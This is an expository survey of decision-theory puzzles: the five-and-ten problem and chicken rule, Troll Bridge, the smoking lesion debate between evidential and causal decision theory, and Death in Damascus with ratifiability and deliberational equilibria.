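The drawback is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen found this unappealing and was not sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Slepnev's version also needs an oracle for provability, which no ordinary program can provide. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the natural equivalent is to take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal.

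Leong calls the rule a hack. In *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, he imagines an agent that pictures a number exactly when it is about to choose that number. Someone might prove from brain scans that the agent will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. If it takes the $10, it must have pictured a 10 instead. Supposing that it takes the $10 therefore gives a contradiction, from which any payoff follows, even though nobody has directly proved which bill it will take.

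Whether this works depends on how thoroughly the agent searches for proofs. "I will picture only a 5" and "if I take the $10, I will picture a 10" together imply "I will not take the $10". An agent with an oracle would see that this is provable, and the chicken rule would apply. An agent with a limited search might find the contradiction but miss the conclusion. Garrabrant made a similar point in an online discussion, that such an agent might fail to prove "I take 5" but succeed in proving "I take 5 and 1+1=2", which can also complete the Löb argument. Leong's objection is therefore strongest against agents that someone could actually build.

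Another way to avoid the problem is to stop maximising. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observed that the failure comes from comparing the chosen act with acts the agent does not take, since only statements about acts not taken can be vacuously true. A satisficer, which takes any act it can prove is good enough, makes no such comparison. If it requires a utility of at least 7, it can take the $10 but can never justify taking the $5. However, an agent that has a default option and looks for something provably better must make the comparison. If its default is the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 would yield a utility of only 1, and so take the $5.

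### Exploring and forgetting

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little doubt does not solve the problem. No physical agent can be certain that its hardware will work, so the other option remains possible, but this does not make the agent's expectations about that option sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be terrible because it would be malfunctioning at the time. If it goes left for this reason, its choice is not based on anything it has learned about the path on the right.

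An agent that explores actually takes each act with some small probability and observes the result. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the $10 and find that it is worth 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and never apply what it learned from them.

Exploration can be harmful when an act is irreversible. Garrabrant's example is an agent that explores by shutting itself off. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, as Demski and Garrabrant show with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and wants someone who would not steal. A theft during random exploration may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a one-off. The applicant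 then learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if it normally stole, the interviewer would notice and not hire it.

Leong proposed in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that the agent forget that it is a maximiser, which is an application of erasure. All it keeps is the knowledge that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected utility is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

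which is highest when p is zero, so it should take the $10. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so the comparison involves no contradiction and no exploration. On this view, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something it still knows.

Leong saw no downside to forgetting here, because the agent doesn't need to know whether it is a maximiser. That is true when the payoff depends only on which bill it takes. But the method covers this problem only because someone has noticed that the trouble comes from the agent being a maximiser.

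### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a more serious problem, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll or go through the stream instead. Crossing safely is worth +10, and going through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

In the version with probabilities, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and stays off the bridge if it gives not crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if the expected utilities are equal. The troll counts the chicken rule as the dumb reason for crossing.

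Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable, so the agent is certain that crossing would get it −10 and goes through the stream.

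Yet if the agent's logic is consistent, it could cross for the ordinary reason that crossing is better, and get +10. It cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so some caution is reasonable. Suppose it gave a probability of q to the bridge blowing up. Crossing would be worth

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

and it should cross whenever q is below one half. But the proof makes the agent certain of the explosion, so it never weighs the risk. Demski notes that it would refuse to cross even if the explosion cost it only 0.000001.

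One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, at least in an earlier version of the problem where the agent acts only on proofs and the troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has therefore proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. Demski agreed that this was not obviously pathological, but compared the agent to a chess player who thinks, "If I made that move I would have to be mad, so my later moves would be terrible too." Such a player could reject a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because she rejects it. Demski's reply is more convincing for the version with probabilities, where the agent could cross as a calculated risk.

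Replacing the chicken rule with exploration does not help, because the troll can treat exploration as a dumb reason to cross too. Demski describes a learning agent that may cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, until it finds the Löb proof and never crosses again. An agent that learns only from rewards, without proving anything, can also fail if it crosses only while exploring and the troll punishes it each time. That agent will keep crossing and collecting the reward if it starts out optimistic enough, but no amount of initial optimism is enough for the agent that proves theorems.

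Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes them vulnerable to Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he suggested a possible solution. An agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed should match what it expects given that it crosses, because otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But the two estimates only have to match in the real situation, and can differ inside a supposition. While supposing that B is provable, the agent could still estimate that crossing is worth +10, and therefore cross. The step from "B is provable" to "B is true" then fails, so the agent never proves B, and the two estimates can agree at +10. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this.

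### A robot that reads its own code

Jessica Taylor rejects the idea that an agent has to imagine an impossible world. Her example is a robot that learns that its source code is a program called A. It feels free to choose X or Y, and chooses X. Later it runs A on the same inputs and finds that A outputs X. If the robot is to say that it could have chosen Y, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y on those inputs, and no such world exists.

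Taylor offers two alternatives. The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. Before choosing, the robot is uncertain what it will do and can reason about what would follow from each act. Once it knows that it chose X, every statement beginning "if I chose Y" is vacuously true and no longer useful. This view avoids impossible worlds, but Taylor sees two drawbacks. Observers with different knowledge will disagree about what was possible, so it is hard for one agent to judge another's choice. And an agent that becomes certain of its act too early will still run into spurious counterfactuals, so it probably needs the chicken rule and has to face the Troll Bridge problem.

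She came to prefer the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A robot whose policy is to choose Y on reading program A cannot be running A, since A outputs X. With that policy, it would have found different code, say program B. Likewise, in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer would have found an empty box. The robot's original question was confused because it combined a different choice with the same code. In the five-and-ten problem, the robot can no longer use a proof that A takes the $5 to infer what would happen if it took the $10, because its code would then not be A. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary. But the robot must then treat what it read earlier as depending on what it would do later, which makes the analysis harder.

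Demski objected that a world with different code could differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose a robot has chosen between two paths many times, and the left path has always given a reward of 10. To consider going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite this history. Perhaps such code is likely only in worlds where the five-and-ten problem is very rare and going right will probably give a reward of 100. The robot would then go right because of a reward that exists only in those worlds.

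Taylor replied that rival accounts have the same difficulty in a worse form. If a robot built to maximise some utility function turns right, there are three possible explanations: turning right does maximise that function, the robot is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. An account that keeps the robot's code fixed has to accept the first, which she considered the strangest. She thought it more natural to conclude that a robot that turns right is not the pure optimiser it believed it was.

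Demski was asking whether comparing such worlds leads to good decisions, not which world is strangest. He gave the example of robots with an exception written into their code. One of them might go right whenever it has done so on no more than a tenth of its turns. If one such robot lives in a world with very high rewards, the real robot will want to imitate it every time its own share of right turns falls that low. It would never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, even though left is always better. Demski admitted that this argument was loose. After Taylor's reply he found her approach more plausible, but he still expected it to fail in this way. Taylor said that the theory was not yet worked out and claimed only that it had better prospects than reasoning about impossible worlds.

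### Running both programs

An analyst outside the problem avoids this difficulty because she can compare two agents, as with the envelopes. She can run one program that takes the $5 and another that takes the $10. The same method works for Troll Bridge. A program that simply crosses, with no chicken rule and no proofs, gives the troll no reason to blow up the bridge and gets +10.

Benson-Tilsen considered giving the agent this method, so that it would search for proofs about what each possible policy would earn in its place, rather than about what follows from its own output. He agreed that this would value the acts correctly as long as the universe responds only to what the agent does. He did not adopt it, because he wanted to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. Such an agent has to find its copies, whereas the analyst already knows where the agent appears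 in the universe program.

People choose correctly without having solved this problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take the $10 can still think about taking the $5, either by considering only the money or by imagining something absurd, such as having gone blind. The absurdity does no harm because she takes the $10 anyway. But an agent that knows it will take the $5, and has an equally absurd idea of what taking the $10 would mean, has no way to discover its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it is about as simple as a decision can be and nobody has yet written down how people get it right, not because they expect future machines to fail at choosing the larger bill.

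## The smoking lesion: when the statistics contradict the agent's own rule

The smoking lesion problem involves only statistics about people who have already chosen, with no predictor or source code. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. Someone who knows all this and would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to smoke.

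Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a real precedent for the story. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both. They assumed that anyone who believed this would keep smoking, but a follower of EDT apparently would not.

### The two verdicts

Schwarz gives smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10:

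| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. EDT then values the options as follows:

smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both options, because smoking does not affect it. Whatever that probability is, smoking is better by 1. EDT would also recommend smoking if the gap between the two conditional probabilities were below 0.1, since an extra 0.1 chance of losing 10 exactly cancels a pleasure worth 1. Here the gap is 0.6, so EDT recommends not smoking.

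Nearly everyone agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. Neal knows of nobody who thinks the agent should refrain in the standard version. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the case as evidence against EDT, and their own theory also recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike a predictor's prediction, does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, has little force here, because a smoker with cancer can reply that she has the lesion, in Neal's words, "through no fault of [her] own".

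### Why the problem may be inconsistent

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski objects that the problem is ill-posed. If everyone follows EDT, and EDT forbids smoking, then nobody smokes. The lesion can't make anyone more likely to smoke, and there are no smokers whose cancer rate could be high. The probability of cancer given smoking, which EDT needs in order to forbid smoking, is then 0/0.

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models the problem with a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is evidence of the gene only if people who want to smoke are more likely to do it. This assumption is easy to miss, and it fails in a population where everyone follows EDT and refrains, because those who want to smoke are then no more likely to smoke than those who don't.

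Sjölander generalizes the charge. In his model, an EDT or CDT agent's theory and beliefs about the population fully determine what the agent does. If their beliefs are accurate, all followers of the same theory act alike, whether or not they have the lesion. For the lesion to affect smoking, some people must follow neither theory, or the lesion must influence people's beliefs or which theory they follow. The charge therefore applies to CDT too. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking is again no evidence of the lesion. CDT's advice stays the same, because it never depended on the correlation.

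### Scoring people who follow some other rule

Leong's answer uses the external view. He accepts that the people in the problem can't all follow EDT, but says an analyst who uses EDT's counterfactuals can still evaluate people who choose in some other way.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that the lesion always causes cancer and nothing else does. Out of habit or craving, 400 of the people with the lesion smoke, as do 100 of the others. These figures give the probabilities above, so the analyst scores smokers at −7 and non-smokers at −2. There is no contradiction, because nobody in the population follows EDT.

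This makes the statistics consistent, but the scores show which people are faring better, while the agent wanted to know what to do. If the analyst persuaded all 1,000 people to give up smoking, 500 would still get cancer and the average utility would be −5. If she persuaded them all to smoke, it would be −4. Comparing these policies therefore favours smoking, even though comparing existing smokers with existing non-smokers favours refraining.

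Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who compares decision theories by the utility a whole population would get from following each one. He proves that CDT never scores worse than EDT on this measure if people's beliefs are accurate and a decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. The lesion problem meets the second condition, but Newcomb's problem may not, because the theory can also affect the prediction.

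The policy-maker can also score rules that were not part of the original dispute. Sjölander defines CDT as maximising the average utility of the population, and proposes a "personal" decision theory under which each person maximises her own utility. Suppose 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, and each gets 1 for the better option and 0 for the other. Everyone smokes under this definition of CDT, so the average is 0.6, compared with 1 under the personal theory. The comparison favours the personal theory because it assumes that people know exactly how each option would turn out for them.

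Suppose a follower of EDT joins the 1,000 people. If she knows that her choice will come from her decision rule, and that the lesion has no influence on that rule, the statistics about habitual smokers don't apply to her. With no other evidence, her chance of cancer is 0.5 whatever she does. Smoking is worth −4 and refraining −5, so she should smoke according to EDT, which is consistent with everything she knows. On Leong's reading, then, the analyst can use the correlation, but an agent who knows herself this well can't.

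### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT makes a similar point about desires. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who notices a craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and giving in to the craving adds nothing to it. If the craving puts her chance of cancer at 0.8, then smoking is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining is worth −8. EDT now recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", and they say that the craving "screens off" the act from the lesion:

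P(cancer | smoke and craving) = P(cancer | craving)

Eells extended the argument to cases with no noticeable craving. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a common cause can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are and believes the cause works this way, she already has all the evidence about the cause that her act could provide. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle".

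Neal suspects the defence is too clever. He suggests that people reach the right answer by thinking about causes, and that the tickle was added afterwards to keep causes out of the explanation. He also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who holds that an agent who can sense the tickle isn't in a genuine smoking lesion problem, so we can't use the case to decide which theory is correct.

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide partly rational people, whose choices may be influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since it requires things such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that it is fair to compare the best version of each theory.

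Another objection, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is that deliberation may stop too soon. Skyrms modelled an agent who gradually becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better. In Newcomb's problem, an undecided follower of EDT leans towards taking one box. As she grows surer of what she will do, her act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction, and two-boxing starts to look better. She can get stuck where the two options have equal value, almost sure she will take one box. With the smoking numbers above, the agent would get stuck where the gap between the two probabilities was exactly 0.1.

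Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop there. While her act still seems to carry evidence, she could learn more about herself by reflecting further. In his model the correlation keeps shrinking even when the options are tied, so an agent may lean towards taking one box at first but always ends up taking both. The correlation only has to become weak enough for the causal advantage to outweigh it.

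### When self-knowledge is not enough

Huttegger accepts that screening can fail, because an agent might believe that hidden factors influence her choice or that a predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. Such an agent does not act with what he calls "integrity", which means choosing based only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. He does not think the belief is irrational, but says it makes her partly an observer of her own behaviour.

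Neal describes a version in which the lesion influences people's decision rules. Everyone knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer, and everyone has the same craving to smoke, so the craving isn't evidence of the lesion. People with the lesion tend to adopt a rule such as CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to adopt a rule that leads them to refrain. This version also meets Sjölander's condition, because the lesion affects which theory people follow.

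Ahmed and Eells both dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who did not know that smoking was a sign of it. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion must work through something other than their decision rule. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone knows about the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause would not affect which rule a rational person used. Neal answers that people can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong for decades, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows, whichever side is right.

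Neal would still smoke in this version. He adds that EDT seems to recommend paying a small sum for a test that reveals whether one has the lesion, and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. Whether EDT recommends this depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose taking the test is not evidence about the lesion. With Schwarz's numbers, a woman who is almost sure she would refrain without the test puts her chance of cancer near 0.2. Testing and then smoking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, compared with −2 for refraining, so she would pay up to 1 for the test. If she put her chance of cancer at 0.5, testing and then smoking would be worth −4, and she would refuse to pay.

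This version also needs agents who don't know which rule they follow. If a woman already knew that she followed EDT, she would have that evidence about the lesion before she chose, and her choice would add nothing to it, just as if she had felt the tickle beforehand.

### Robots that cannot see their own desires

Demski tried to build a version in which every agent follows EDT and the correlation still exists. His robots have two parts. One holds the robot's beliefs and has no information about its utility function. The other combines these beliefs with the utility function to calculate each act's value. The robots can't observe this calculation, so they act on their desires without knowing what those desires are.

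Some of the robots are "smoke-lovers", for whom smoking is worth +10. The rest get no pleasure from it and lose 1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
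| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all of this except which kind they are. They also sometimes explore. If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would choose to smoke. But if smoke-lovers always smoked, a robot that smoked could be almost certain of being destroyed, while one that refrained could feel safe, so smoke-lovers would stop. They settle at a rate in between, where they value both options equally. As in Schwarz's example, this happens when smoking raises the probability of the bad outcome by exactly 0.1.

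A commenter on the post worked out the rates. Let n be the proportion of robots that are smoke-lovers and p the probability that a smoke-lover smokes. Suppose first that p is much larger than the exploration rate. Practically every smoker is then a smoke-lover and will be destroyed, so smoking is worth −90. Among the robots that refrain, the proportion of smoke-lovers is (n − pn)/(1 − pn). The options are equal in value when

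100(n − pn)/(1 − pn) = 90, which gives p = 10 − 9/n

This is a positive probability only if n is above 0.9. Suppose 95 robots out of 100 are smoke-lovers. Then p is about 0.53, so 50 of them smoke and 45 refrain. The 5 other robots also refrain. A robot that refrains therefore has a 45/50 chance of being destroyed, so refraining is also worth −90.

When n is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than they would by exploring. Say they smoke k times as often as the exploration rate. The proportion of smoke-lovers among smokers is kn/(kn + 1 − n). Nearly all robots refrain, so the proportion among those that refrain is about n. Setting the difference to 0.1 gives

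k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

For n = 0.5, k is 1.5. Suppose there are 10,000 robots of each kind and one in 1,000 explores by smoking. Then 15 smoke-lovers and 10 other robots smoke. A smoker has a 60% chance of being destroyed and a robot that refrains has a 50% chance, so both options are worth −50 to a smoke-lover. The commenter's computer simulation matched both formulas.

An outside analyst can see that refraining saves no robot. Every smoke-lover is destroyed, with a utility of −90 if it smokes and −100 if it doesn't. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT always smoke, so they get 10 more utility than those that refrain. When n is 0.5, nearly all smoke-lovers that follow EDT refrain and gain nothing by it. Demski's version therefore keeps the usual verdict against EDT. It also removes the inconsistency, because the robots' own choices produce the statistics they rely on.

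Demski argued that an updateless agent would do no better, because the robot has no useful earlier standpoint from which it knows less. Another commenter suggested that each robot could choose a policy that consults its true utility function, in which case all of them might switch to CDT. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would object, because they don't know their own utility function and would worry that a successor following CDT might smoke. He admitted that the robots are badly designed, but thought they were a reasonable model of one way people don't know their own values.

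### A payoff table that favours EDT

Johannes Treutlein replied to *Smoking Lesion Steelman* with a case in which the same ignorance hurts CDT. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, but no robot minds being destroyed. A smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 utility. If it survives, it later becomes terribly sick and loses 100, for a total of −90. Other robots get −100 from smoking, and every robot gets 0 from not smoking.

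Suppose half the robots are smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates the value of smoking as

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and refrains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that no other kind of robot would ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and will be destroyed. It values smoking at about +10 and smokes. From outside, this is the better choice, because every smoke-lover is in fact going to be destroyed.

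EDT's success here depends on what the robot already believes about who smokes. If smoke-lovers had so far smoked only when exploring, and had done so as often as the other robots, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover. EDT would then also arrive at −40, and the smoke-lovers would continue not to smoke. EDT recommends smoking only if at least 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers.

A commenter defended CDT by retelling the case as a story about a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic deeds and afflicts evil people with a lifelong itch. People don't know whether they are good or evil. The commenter argued that a good person who believes most people are evil should leave the sword alone, because on her evidence she is probably evil too. She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but the feeling would be extra information, which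 the original problem rules out.

I find this convincing as a judgment about what is reasonable on the agent's evidence before she acts, but good people who take the sword still do better on the outside score than good people who leave it. Demski called the case an excellent example and wanted a theory that could use the information in an act without treating the act as a way of changing one's utility function. He proposed comparing each act with its alternative while keeping whatever evidence the act provides. In his own case, a robot that smokes is probably doomed and would be just as doomed if it refrained, so smoking gains 10. Treutlein showed, and Demski conceded, that this proposal fails in the new case. If refraining leaves a robot with a 0.5 chance of being a smoke-lover, refraining gains 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40, more than the 10 gained by smoking.

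Treutlein attributed the problem to the utilities the robots use. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, it still uses a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot used the other kind's utilities for that possibility, both kinds would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so they could not learn from the choice which kind they were.

### Conditioning on every input

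Demski wrote his post partly to find a good argument for CDT, since he thought updateless reasoning could handle the other main objection to EDT, a case called XOR blackmail. He considered the idea that CDT and EDT agree for an ideal agent that can condition on every input to its decision. Let I stand for all those inputs and K for a state that the act does not cause. If anything that links K to the act does so through I, then

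P(K | A and I) = P(K | I)

EDT and CDT then use the same probabilities, so each act has the same value under both theories. In the robots' case, the missing input is the utility function. A robot that knew it was a smoke-lover would expect to be destroyed whatever it did, so both theories would recommend smoking.

On this view, CDT corrects for an agent's inability to see all its inputs by ignoring correlations that would disappear if the agent had the missing information. Demski called the idea plausible but had no proof of it. Treutlein's case counts against the correction, but not against the claim that CDT and EDT agree when the agent is fully informed. A fully informed smoke-lover in that case would smoke under either theory and get 10. Without the information, it would refrain under CDT but still smoke under EDT, given suitable beliefs about who smokes.

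EDT also needs less correcting than people sometimes think. One commenter imagined an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is 50% as far as the agent knows, but for a cost of 10 it can do a calculation that will move the figure to 1% or 99%. Attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. Calculating first, then going ahead only if the answer is 99%, is worth

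0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

The commenter argued that EDT would sometimes skip the calculation. If the agent normally attempts missions only after calculating a 99% chance, then attempting one is evidence that the chance is 99%. Demski replied that the agent also knows it hasn't done the calculation, and EDT takes this into account. The commenter came to think the example shows roughly how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories differ.

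Newcomb's problem is harder to fit into this account. Demski suggested that the usual causal diagram of the problem may be wrong, as FDT implies, and that CDT might always do at least as well as EDT if it had the right diagram. The difficulty from the envelope problem also returns, because an agent that knows a deterministic rule and all its inputs can work out what it will do.

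## Death in Damascus: when expecting an act changes its value

In the smoking lesion, CDT recommends smoking regardless of what the agent expects to do, because smoking is better by the same amount in every state. When neither act is better in every state, an agent who follows CDT has to estimate which state is actual, and her expectations about her own choice can change that estimate. The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978).

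A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death's appointment book is written weeks in advance and names a city based on highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in, and he knows all this.

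### Why the traveller cannot settle

Suppose the predictions are perfect, survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0. Let x be the traveller's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. Since the book is always right, x is also his credence that it names Aleppo. CDT holds this credence fixed while comparing the cities:

Aleppo: 1 − x

Damascus: x

Suppose a man in Damascus must either stay there or go to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. Let x be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. If x is 0.8, going to Aleppo is worth 0.2 and staying in Damascus is worth 0.8, so he should stay. But as he comes to expect that he will stay, he has more reason to think Death is in Damascus, and x falls. Once x reaches 0.1, going is worth 0.9 and he should go. The two values are equal only when x is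 0.5. If the journey lowers the value of going by 0.1, going is worth 0.9 − x, and the two values are equal when x is 0.45.

He could ignore this feedback. The article *Death in Damascus* in the online encyclopaedia Arbital describes a follower of CDT who initially gives himself a 0.01% chance of travelling. After hearing Death, he is 99.99% sure that Damascus is the fatal city, so he flees to Aleppo. He decides quickly, but on the assumption that he will almost certainly stay.

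EDT gives a stable answer. Given that the man goes to a particular city, Death is there, so both cities are worth 0, or Aleppo is worth −0.1 if the journey lowers its value. *Death in Damascus* points out that a follower of EDT therefore spends his last day wherever he is more comfortable.

At the balance point, a traveller who follows CDT values each city at 0.5, although he is certain to die. He gets this value by varying his act while holding the book fixed, which is an inconsistent counterfactual if the predictor is perfect. This valuation can also cost him money. Suppose he can pay 0.4 for a ticket that is worth 1 to him if he survives. He calculates that the ticket adds 0.5 to the value of either city, so he buys it and always loses the 0.4.

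When an agent supposes that she does something she has every reason to avoid, it is hard to say what else should change. *Why would you do that?* (2019) gives the example of someone who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If we suppose that she goes there with motives that make sense of going, she is no longer afraid, and the theory may wrongly recommend going. If we keep her fear, going is a glitch in her brain, and she would probably turn round at once. The choice between these suppositions matters for the traveller because Death may use his motives to predict where he will go. If he had motives for going to Aleppo, Death would have foreseen them. If he went there because of a glitch, he might escape, but only if Death sometimes makes mistakes.

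### Choosing what one would still endorse

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only a ratifiable act, meaning one she would still endorse once she expected to choose it. To test an act, she supposes that she has decided on it, adjusts her other beliefs to fit, and compares all her options again. He used the idea to defend EDT in Newcomb's problem. Whichever choice an agent expects to make there, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

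In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice, because whichever one the traveller expects to choose, he would rather choose the other. Harper observed that a 50–50 mixture of the two is ratifiable. If the traveller expects to let a fair coin decide, he has no reason to think Death is in one city rather than the other, so he prefers neither city to the coin toss.

Paul Weirich ruled out this solution by supposing that Death would know about the coin and come for the man wherever he was. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that such penalties artificially restrict the agent's options. But he also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it, so a man with no coin still needs advice.

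### Updating until the credences settle

In Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, the traveller shifts his credence towards whichever city currently looks better. Suppose he starts with x at 0.2 and at each step moves it by a quarter of the difference between the two values. Aleppo looks better by 0.6, so x rises by 0.15 to 0.35, then to 0.425 and 0.4625, approaching 0.5. If he instead moves x by the whole difference, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and never settles. Armendt notes that a process with separate steps may swing back and forth like this, but will converge if the steps shrink suitably.

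In Newcomb's problem, the same process makes a follower of CDT increasingly confident that she will take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, it ends when the two cities have equal expected value. The traveller then has no further reason to revise his credences, but he must still choose a city.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. His "deliberational causal decision theory" requires her credences about her own acts to be in equilibrium. Gradually updating these credences only shows that an equilibrium exists, and an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium from the start. For a finite number of acts and states, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, as long as small changes in her credences lead to only small changes in the updated ones. If there are several equilibria, she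 should be in one with the highest utility.

According to Arntzenius, being in this state is a "mixed decision". He distinguishes it from deciding to go to Aleppo with a chance of one half, because people rarely have a suitable randomising device, and setting one would be a further act. His theory therefore judges the traveller's credences and does not recommend a city. He calls this view "odd, to say the least". In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer objects that in many unstable cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

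Joyce reaches the equilibrium by requiring an agent to use all the freely available information that bears on her choice before she acts. In an unstable problem, her own deliberation keeps giving her more of this information until her credences settle. Her options then have equal expected utility, and she may pick either. She will have grounds for regret whichever she picks, but Joyce doesn't think this makes the choice irrational.

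Armendt drops the requirement to reach equilibrium. He thinks CDT gives correct advice at every moment, based on the agent's beliefs at the time. If deliberating longer has a downside, or the camel is about to leave, the agent can reasonably stop early and do whatever looks best. He adds that people who recognise this sort of problem can "just pick", since they know that full deliberation would end in a tie. This is useful because the exact equilibrium is hard to find when the payoffs are uneven.

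### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that unstable cases refute CDT. In Arntzenius's version of one of them, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but not if he is one himself:

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. CDT therefore values pressing at

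0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

and recommends it. But he also believes that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, and that nobody who would refrain is one. Once he is sure that he will press, the value of pressing becomes

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press, because one shouldn't choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

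Johnny's initial 1% credence that he is a psychopath already depends on a prediction about whether he will press. If 90% of people who press are psychopaths and nobody else is, he can be 1% sure that he is a psychopath only if he is about 1.1% sure that he will press. So CDT recommends pressing on the basis of a belief that he holds because he expects not to press. Schwarz argues more generally that we can't stipulate an agent's initial beliefs and apply CDT to them if her beliefs respond to her deliberation. Johnny's beliefs do respond, so whichever option he was ready to choose, he would prefer the other.

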